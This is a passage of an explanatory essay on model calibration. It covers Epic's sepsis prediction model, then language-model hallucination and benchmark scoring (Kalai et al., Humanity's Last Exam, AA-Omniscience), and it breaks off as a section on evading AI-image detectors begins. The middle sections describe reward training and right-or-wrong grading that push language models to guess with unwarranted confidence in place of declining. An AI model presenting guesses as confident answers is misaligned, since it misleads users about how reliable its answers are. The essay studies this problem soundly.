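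Epic replied that the analysis had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. According to Fierce Healthcare, a spokesperson said Michigan's low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. The company also rejected the charge of secrecy, saying its customers' administrators can see the full formula.

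Epic is right that a higher threshold reduces false alarms, but the threshold can't explain the model's low AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on it. With a higher threshold, the model would also have caught fewer than the 33% of sepsis cases it caught at Michigan. EHRIntelligence quotes a study of Epic's model in which raising the threshold caused the model to miss more cases than the researchers considered acceptable and made late detection worse.

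### Ranking patients and stating their risk

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. A doctor weighing the harm of an unnecessary antibiotic against the danger of untreated sepsis needs to know the patient's actual risk. *Perioperative risk scores*, an article on predictions for surgical patients, explains two measures that statisticians use to describe errors in predicted risks. Calibration-in-the-large compares the average predicted risk with the overall rate of events. The calibration slope measures whether the predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough.

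Both come from fitting one equation to the patients' results. If p is the stated risk and q the actual rate among patients with that stated risk, then

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b · log(p / (1 − p))

A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. The fitted value of b is the calibration slope. To measure calibration-in-the-large, statisticians fix b at 1 and estimate a. The estimate is negative when the model overstates risk and positive when the model understates it.

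Suppose a is 0 and the slope is 0.5. Then 75% of the patients with a stated risk of 90% have the event, as do 25% of those with a stated risk of 10%. These predictions are too extreme in both directions, so their average could still be right.

Suppose a model overstates every patient's risk, and only 7% of the patients it puts at 20% develop sepsis. A risk of 20% means odds of 0.25, and 7% means odds of about 0.075, so the model overstates these patients' odds by a factor of 3.3. If the factor is the same for every patient, the slope is 1 and a is −1.2. The ranking and the AUROC are unaffected, but every threshold that the hospital bases on the stated risks is in the wrong place.

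| Risk at which the hospital wants to treat | Actual risk of patients whose stated risk is that high | Stated risk at which it should treat |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2% | 27% |
| 20% | 7% | 45% |
| 50% | 23% | 77% |

A hospital that treats patients with a risk of 20% or more accepts up to four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Among patients with a stated risk of 20%, it would actually give 13 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. It would also treat everyone with a stated risk between 20% and 45%, even though their actual risk is below its 20% threshold.

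Errors of this size occur in practice. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid cancer model that had an AUROC of nearly 0.90 on patients from a different place. Its calibration slope on those patients was only 0.304, and about 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted.

A hospital can avoid the problem if it uses the scores only to trigger alerts. It can use its own past cases to find the threshold that gives an acceptable number of alerts and missed cases, without treating the score as a probability. In the example, it would set the threshold at 45 instead of 20. However, a doctor who sees a score of 45 may still read it as a 45% risk.

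### Definitions, patients and local practice

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the original Epic model have found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. One reason for the range is that no single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers have to choose a definition they can apply to records. Epic used billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the 2021 study's authors said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone were an imprecise definition with little clinical meaning. His team used a surveillance definition from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, together with diagnostic codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ damage.

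Dutta's team tested Epic's revised model on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three definitions of sepsis to measure how much the definition matters. Sepsis-3 is common in research, SEP-1 is used for official reports on hospital quality, and the CDC designed the Adult Sepsis Event for surveillance.

| Definition | Share of visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 |
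| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 |

Sepsis was 2.4 times as common under the Sepsis-3 definition as under SEP-1, so no single set of predicted risks could be calibrated for all three definitions. A model whose average prediction matched the Sepsis-3 rate would overstate the SEP-1 rate by the same factor.

The definition also sets the official onset of sepsis, which may be later than when doctors would want to treat it. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In a case with that average gap, a correct prediction made five hours before the official onset would come two hours after clinicians would have started treatment.

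The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of nine hospitals, the original model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

A single hospital's mix of patients can also change quickly. Michigan switched off the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* says that distribution shift could have caused the increase, but that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. Kamran and colleagues cite a finding that the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in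 alerts. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would therefore have missed the problem.

### Scores before and after doctors act

A model can get a high AUROC by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis. When a doctor orders antibiotics or a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood), a model that reads the order in the patient's record may raise the patient's risk score. The prediction will often be right, but the doctor learns nothing from it. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer.

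To measure this, Kamran's team calculated the original model's performance on 77,582 stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020 in three ways. They used all scores up to discharge, then only those from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, and finally only those from before any sign that doctors had begun to act. The signs were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients. For each stay, the team used the highest score in the period, since that score determines whether a real alert would fire.

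| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before doctors began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had acted before the patient met the definition of sepsis. A warning would therefore be most useful in the situation the last row describes, where the model ranked patients no better than chance.

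Besides leakage, a lack of data early in a stay could have contributed to the fall. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 orders in their records when doctors first acted, compared with 79 when they met the definition. To separate the two effects, the team built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' scores, basic personal details and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 over the same two periods, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. A lack of early data could therefore explain more than half of the Epic model's drop, and that model's reliance on doctors' orders may explain the rest.

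An AUROC slightly below 0.5 may partly reflect the scoring method. Patients who never have sepsis or a suspicious order get scores for their whole stay, often several days, and each score is another chance of a high maximum. Patients who develop sepsis have far fewer scores before the cut-off, because half of them met the definition within five hours. This difference lowers the AUROC of any model, including the simple one. Hospitals face a related problem in practice, since long stays create many opportunities for false alerts.

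Leakage can damage calibration when a model moves to another hospital. Suppose doctors at one hospital order blood cultures only when they strongly suspect sepsis, and 30% of the patients tested have it. At another, doctors test everyone with a fever, and 10% of those tested have sepsis. A model trained at the first hospital will raise the score by the same amount for a blood culture at either hospital, so it will overstate the risk for tested patients at the second.

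### Calibration drift and local repair

A model with fixed weights can also become less accurate over time at a hospital where it first performed well. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* lists three common causes: the outcome becomes more or less frequent, doctors change how they treat patients, or measurements become more precise. The gradual loss of agreement between predicted and actual risk is called calibration drift. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* reports that this happened to EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death shortly after heart surgery, as the patient population changed.

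*Validation is not enough* followed several clinical systems after hospitals deployed them. Calibration worsened earlier and more than ranking did, and the AUROC often stayed acceptable for a long time. The decline was more closely associated with changes in how hospitals produced their data, such as missing or late inputs, than with changes in the patients. This doesn't prove that the data problems caused the drift. But hospitals can monitor missing inputs immediately, whereas they can check calibration only after enough patients have had an outcome.

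The simplest repair, called Platt scaling, is to estimate a and b on recent local patients and use the equation above to correct each stated risk. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* used it for models of sepsis and delirium because it suits small data sets. In the example where 20% meant 7%, it would subtract 1.2 from everyone's log odds and remove the error. Temperature scaling, which adjusts only the slope, couldn't do this because it leaves a stated risk of 50% at 50%.

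Local recalibration can't improve a poor ranking. As long as b is positive, it keeps patients in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. At Michigan in 2021, perfectly calibrated risks would have been 12% for patients with an alert and 5% for those without, which would hardly help a doctor decide whom to treat. Recalibration also can't fix errors that differ between groups of patients with the same score, or a definition of sepsis that doctors don't find useful.

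A hospital that wants a better ranking has to change the model, for example by adding new inputs or retraining it from scratch. Retraining needs far more data than estimating a and b. In Dutta's study, two critical access hospitals, which are small and typically rural, had only 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them in over five months. That might be enough to estimate a and b, but a complex model trained on so few cases would probably learn many accidental patterns.

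A useful alert can also make its own model look miscalibrated. Suppose the model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of sepsis, and the alert prompts treatment that prevents a third of the cases. Only 20 patients then develop sepsis, so the model seems to overstate the risk. If the hospital lowered the stated risk to 20%, some similar patients might fall below the alert threshold and miss the treatment.

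### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 to address criticisms of the first. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can train it on their own records. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while over 100 organisations still used the original, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

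The team tested the revised model on 227,091 visits in four US health systems, all of which had trained it locally. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold to catch 60% of Sepsis-3 cases. The second AUROC in the table uses only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

| Health system | Threshold | AUROC | AUROC before doctors acted | Patients with an alert who had sepsis |
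|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

The original model had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, so the revised model clearly ranks patients better. It also retains most of its performance when only scores from before doctors acted are counted, which is where the original was weakest. At Michigan, it detected 60% of sepsis cases at a 17% false-positive rate, compared with 33% at the same rate for the original in 2021, although the two studies defined sepsis differently.

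A hospital can't copy another's alert threshold. A score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to 37 at Emory, even after local training. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, possibly far fewer.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if blood count results aren't available yet, so the study excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught 42% of cases there instead of 60%. Doctors may have recognised sepsis in many of them without help, since they were very ill on arrival.

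Most alerts are still false, and the burden on staff looks heavier when each score is counted separately. The median patient at Michigan received 93 scores. Across the four systems, staff would have to check 21 to 35 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would considerably reduce the number of alerts but wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

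Alerts could also have influenced the results. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only after doctors order a culture and give antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do both. Wong and colleagues (2026) respond that the rate of sepsis didn't change after the new model arrived, and that an older alert was already in place. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the revised model at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing doctors the scores. Its AUROC there was 0.89, in the same range as at the other four systems, so alerts probably didn't inflate those systems' results by much.

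The AUROC of 0.89 is partly due to easy comparisons, because about two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, whom doctors would find harder to tell apart, the AUROC was 0.75.

Dutta's team reported that the revised model, unlike the original, did not perform significantly worse when they counted only scores from before treatment. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, its Sepsis-3 AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure that reflects the share of alerts that are right rose in the same test, so the mix of patients had probably changed too. That makes it hard to tell how much of the fall in AUROC comes from leakage.

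Calibration remained poor despite local training on about 250,000 visits. According to the study, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and fewer than half of even the highest-scoring patients had sepsis. The expected calibration error under Sepsis-3 was 0.05. A model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have had a lower error, 0.029, because only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis.

### Effects on patients

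Better predictions help patients only if doctors respond in time and the treatment works. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic responded to Kamran's study by saying several organisations had tested the same model in clinical use and published positive effects on patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests better outcomes with Epic's model. In that study, Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert and found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards.

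This result may be misleading, because Cull's team identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking for sepsis may record more mild cases. Suppose 20 of 100 sepsis patients died before a hospital adopted the alert. Afterwards, the hospital records 100 similar patients, again with 20 deaths, plus 80 milder cases with two deaths. The odds of dying fall from 20:80 to 22:158, a drop of 44%, even though the alert saved nobody. Recorded cases would have to increase greatly to produce the whole effect, so some of the benefit could be real. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the model.

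Researchers have reported higher AUROCs for rival tools. Wong and colleagues (2026) write that COMPOSER, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System and Sepsis Watch generally outperform Epic's revised model on this measure. Dutta's team mentions SepsisFinder, with an AUROC of 0.95, and DeepAISE, with 0.90 in intensive care, but researchers had tested both only on past records. Comparisons between these figures are unreliable because a single model's AUROC changed so much with the definition of sepsis and the choice of patients.

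Researchers have published thousands of sepsis models, but according to Dutta and colleagues, relatively few studies have shown an effect on patients. The 2026 validations of Epic's revised model weren't designed to test for such an effect. A trial that randomly assigned wards or patients to the alert could test for it. Counting deaths among all patients, not just those recorded as having sepsis, would keep a change in who is diagnosed from being mistaken for an improvement in survival.

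## How well language models know when they are wrong

A sepsis model gives every patient a risk score, so a hospital can at least compare the scores with what happened. A language model produces text, and it usually writes a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Researchers call a plausible but false statement a hallucination. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

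None of the three answers gave any sign of doubt. The doubt was visible only to someone who had asked more than once.

### Three kinds of confidence

The probabilities that a language model gives to possible next words determine the probability of each complete answer. Chat applications don't normally show these probabilities, but developers can obtain them from some models. They are easiest to interpret on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. A free-text answer can be worded in many ways. For example, if a model gives 0.4 to "30 September", 0.3 to "September 30" and 0.3 to other dates, its confidence in that date is 70%, even though no single wording has a probability above 0.4.

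Anyone can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates this number the same way as the rest of its text, so it may not match the probability the model assigned to its answer.

A user can also gauge a model's confidence by asking the same question in several separate conversations and counting how often the answers match, although ten answers cost ten times as much as one. The comparison would have exposed the guessed birthdays, but it misses errors that a model makes consistently. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the right answer is 1. If eight of the ten answers had been 2, a user who relied on agreement would have been 80% confident of a wrong answer.

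### What preference training does to calibration

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. They often use reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a high reward more probable.

Early evidence on calibration was encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models' probabilities were well calibrated on varied multiple-choice questions. To measure confidence in free-text answers, they asked a model whether its own proposed answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". They also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question correctly, and the models adjusted these predictions when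 the question came with hints or source material.

However, replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Good calibration on ordinary multiple-choice questions may therefore not carry over to cases where the model should reject every answer offered.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the two calibration charts.

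The two stages have different training objectives, which may explain the change. Suppose that on a certain type of question, option A is right 60% of the time, B 20%, and C and D 10% each. Pretraining minimises the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model assigns to the right option. This average is lowest, at 1.09, when the model's probabilities are exactly 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. If the model raises A to 90% and splits the rest among B, C and D in the same proportions as before, the average loss rises to 1.40, so pretraining discourages overconfidence.

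Suppose that reinforcement learning gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A model that picks among four options with their calibrated probabilities (60% for A, then 20%, 10% and 10%) scores 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42 points on average, while one that always picks A scores 0.60. The reward pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its pretrained version, so the shift is only partial. If human raters also prefer answers that sound certain, the reward will make the wording more confident too.

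A model can become less calibrated without giving more false answers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, notes that post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. For example, if A is the right answer 60% of the time, always picking A can raise a model's accuracy from 42% to 60% while making it less calibrated.

### Why pretraining leads to errors

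Kalai and colleagues argue that a pretrained model will produce some false statements even if its training text contains none. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true.

Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution, and so are valid, and the other half are random picks from a set E of plausible errors. A language model can take this test. It counts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The paper proves that

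error rate ≥ 2 · (share of the test it gets wrong) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and |V| is the number of valid statements. δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to all the statements it classifies as valid and the total probability of those same statements in the training distribution.

The proof bounds the probability of accepted and rejected errors separately. If the model accepts a share s of the errors in E, it generates them with a total probability of at least s, because each has a probability above 1/|E|. If it also rejects valid statements that make up a share r of the real text, it must give all the statements it rejects a total probability of at least r − δ. The valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest goes to rejected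 errors. The model therefore generates errors with a total probability of at least s + r − |V|/|E| − δ. Since the test is half valid and half false statements, s + r is twice the share the model gets wrong.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. It will do badly when tested on whether such dates are correct, so it must also generate wrong birthdays.

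The result depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, multiplying their probabilities by the same factor, then rescaling the whole distribution to sum to 1, would lower the training loss. No such improvement is possible once the model has reached a minimum of the loss. δ is a weak measure of calibration, so the proof implies that a pretrained model with good calibration will make errors.

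For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the paper also estimates how common errors will be. It uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound subtracts several corrections, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This correction is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for 100 million, so the bound is informative only for large training sets.

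Models make errors when they lack facts, but also when they repeat falsehoods from their training text or are poorly suited to a task. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and counted the Ds correctly. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepSeek-V3's trouble with this task came from the model itself and not its training data.

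The proof allows for a language model that never hallucinates. A program could hold a fixed list of questions and answers, use a calculator for sums, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but it would be a very poor model of human text, so its δ would be large. The word "calibrated" in the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* refers to the probabilities a model assigns to pieces of text. A model can still give accurate percentages for its confidence in its answers, or decline to answer, without inventing facts.

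### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues think it often fails to do so because developers compete on benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a chance c of being right earns c points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average even if c is tiny.

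"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale from 1 to 10, but its rules may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. Let t be the confidence above which the examiner wants an answer. A right answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is

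c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when c/(1 − c) > t/(1 − t), which is the same as c > t. The best policy is therefore to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two-thirds.)

For example, two models might each be able to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one abstains, while the other guesses and gets four right.

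| Penalty for an error | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 64 |
| 1 point (t = 0.5) | 60 | 28 |
| 3 points (t = 0.75) | 60 | −44 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the guessing model ranks higher despite its 36 false answers. Some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised errors to discourage guessing.

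Other researchers had already proposed penalising language models for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the confidence threshold, t, so that a model can adapt its behaviour. A model whose answers to three questions have a 95%, 80% and 60% chance of being right should give all three at t = 0.5, two at t = 0.75 and one at t = 0.9. They call this behavioural calibration. Evaluators can check it by comparing errors and right answers at different thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

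They also want penalties in established benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, not just in special tests for hallucination. Developers have little reason to improve their score on one special test if doing so lowers their rank on all the others.

### Where the argument is open to doubt

The claim about incentives is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The review of benchmarks shows what they reward but doesn't measure how much those rewards affect training. A direct test would be to train the same model under each scoring rule and compare how often it hallucinates.

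A penalty also doesn't give a model an accurate estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Suppose a model acts as if it were 90% sure of each answer in a group, but only 60% of them are right. At t = 0.75 it will give them all and score an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points per question. The low score is evidence of overconfidence, but developers still have to find a way to correct it.

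Confidence thresholds don't work well for long answers. If a biography contains 20 independent statements, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 36%. If any falsehood counts as an error, a model with a 75% threshold should refuse to write the biography, although a reader might be glad to have 19 true statements out of 20. Kalai and colleagues agree that it would be natural to count degrees of hallucination here. A model that is unsure can also leave out doubtful details or ask a question, and the scheme doesn't account for these alternatives to "I don't know".

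Under a single penalty, a wrong film date also counts as much against a model as a wrong drug dose. The paper says the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but calls this impractical because harm depends on the user and the application. A stated threshold, even an arbitrary one, at least means that all models are scored by the same rule.

Giving models a search engine reduces hallucinations, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful. Many benchmarks also use a language model to mark the answers, which can add to the problem because it may accept wrong ones. If the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers, then at a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, answering raises the expected score whenever the true chance of being right is above 72%, rather than 75%.

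### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

One of the nine right-or-wrong benchmarks also records stated confidence. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, describe 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics. The evaluators ask each model for an answer and for its confidence from 0% to 100%. They then calculate a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging, and takes the square root at the end:

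RMS error = √[ sum over bins of (n_bin / N) · (accuracy − mean confidence)² ]

The RMS error gives large gaps more weight than the ECE does. If half the answers have a gap of 20 points and the other half have none, the ECE is 10 points and the RMS error is 14.

The table shows some results from the 2025 paper, followed by Scale AI's figures from February 2026 as reported in an encyclopedia entry, *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column gives the calibration error of an imaginary model with the same accuracy that always claims 100% confidence. That error equals the share of questions it gets wrong.

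| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error if it always claimed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73 | 92 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 80 | 87 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |

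GPT-4o's figures are consistent with a model that was about 92% confident in every answer and right on fewer than 3% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was far more accurate, but its calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was only four points below that of a model that never expressed doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 got fewer questions right than Gemini but had a slightly lower calibration error.

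Calibration errors have fallen a lot since 2025, but much of the drop comes from higher accuracy. If an overconfident model answers more questions correctly, its calibration error falls even if its stated confidence stays the same. The next table gives averages for all eight models in the 2025 paper, then for the nine most accurate entries with a published calibration error on two leaderboards, Scale AI's August 2025 page for *Humanity's Last Exam* and Scale Labs' November 2026 page for the same exam.

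| Results | Mean accuracy | Mean calibration error | Error if all claimed 100% | Ratio of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 6% | 83 | 94 | 89% |
| August 2025 | 19% | 59 | 81 | 73% |
| November 2026 | 43% | 44 | 57 | 77% |

The mean error nearly halved between the first row and the last. The improvement was modest, however, when measured against a model that is always certain, and all of it came before August 2025. The comparison is rough, because some developers may have several entries on the leaderboards and the nine best models aren't representative of all models. But it gives no sign that calibration has kept improving independently of accuracy.

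The averages also hide large differences in calibration between models. In November 2026, the most accurate entry got 54.8% of questions right and had an RMS calibration error of 39. The next two had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but errors of 20 and 51. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than this error, so average confidence was at most about 67% for the first of these two and 97% for the second. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had already reported much lower calibration errors on this benchmark for those two models than for their predecessors. Hard questions therefore don't inevitably lead to poor calibration.

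The way the organisers chose the questions makes every model look more overconfident than it would on ordinary questions. They gave each question to several leading models and kept it only if the models failed, or did no better than chance on a multiple-choice question. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter and went to human reviewers. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on questions selected this way. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets exactly 200 wrong. If an examiner keeps only those 200, the model's confidence is still 80%, but its accuracy is zero.

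Models released later were not used in the filtering, though they probably share some weaknesses with those that were. Some of the fall in calibration error could therefore be due to the filtering having less effect as models became less like the ones used to choose the questions. The figures are most useful for comparing models of the same period. They don't measure how often a model is wrong on everyday questions when its stated confidence is 90%.

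Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, since a confident correct answer then counts as a confident error. According to the encyclopedia entry, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the benchmark's team partly confirmed this. Such mistakes matter more as models improve. If 10% of the key were wrong, a model that really answered 3% of questions correctly would lose about 0.3 percentage points of measured accuracy, while one that answered 60% correctly would lose about six.

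*HLE-Verified* (2026) revised faulty questions in the benchmark and compared the accuracy and calibration error of eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, before and after the revision. In September 2026 the benchmark's organisers also released a version with corrections from outside experts and harder replacements for some easy questions, so later scores may not be comparable with those in the tables.

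Users can't tell which answers to trust from a low calibration error, since a model can achieve one by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Scale Labs calls calibration error an important metric but ranks models by accuracy alone, so a developer can't raise a model's rank by making it express doubt when it is likely to be wrong.

### A benchmark that gives credit for declining

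*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that tests whether a model can recall facts and abstain when it can't. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs it on questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't change the score. This is Kalai's rule with a penalty of one point, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

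When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored just above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score, 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell, so results on the new version can't be compared with the old ones.

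Artificial Analysis' new *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46. The published scores are enough to estimate how each model handled the questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Share of its right and wrong answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |
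| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |

Claude Fable 5.1 could answer more of the questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but when it couldn't answer, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. About one in four of its definite answers was false, compared with one in 14 for Gemini 4 Carbon. A high net score can come from broad knowledge or from declining at the right time, and declining at the right time is more useful to someone who can't check the answers.

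Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for an error is less than about half the credit for a right answer. With a penalty of three points, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2. But the models answered under a penalty of one, and either might decline more often if the question stated a higher threshold. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state thresholds because otherwise a model's ranking depends on a trade-off that its developer had to guess.

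Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among responses that weren't right. A model with little knowledge can achieve a low rate by declining almost every question. On the older version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. On the new version, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but it wasn't among the top three on net score, which means it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

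There is little sign that developers have trained their models on the published questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated, and the average difference was only 0.2 points.

These results also bear on the argument about incentives, because right-or-wrong grading evidently doesn't prevent a developer from training a model to decline to answer. When the benchmark appeared, most well-known benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining, yet Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates among the leading models and also led on net score. Right-or-wrong grading does penalize that choice, since Gemini 4 Carbon would score nine points below Claude Fable 5.1 on a test that counts only right answers.

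## AI-image detectors whose confidence fails under attack

A single attack on a detector of AI-made images can involve an adversarial input, an evaded detector and miscalibrated confidence. The attacker usually wants to pass off an AI image as a photograph, so an adversarial input that works also evades the detector. If the detector assigns high confidence to its wrong answer, a moderator who relies on that confidence has no reason to look at the image again.

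### What detectors learn and what platforms remove

To train a detector, engineers collect and label photographs and AI-made images. Many start from a large network that has already learned to recognise what pictures show, such as OpenAI's CLIP, and train only a small final layer on the two classes. The detector scores each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be AI-made, and usually flags those above 0.5.

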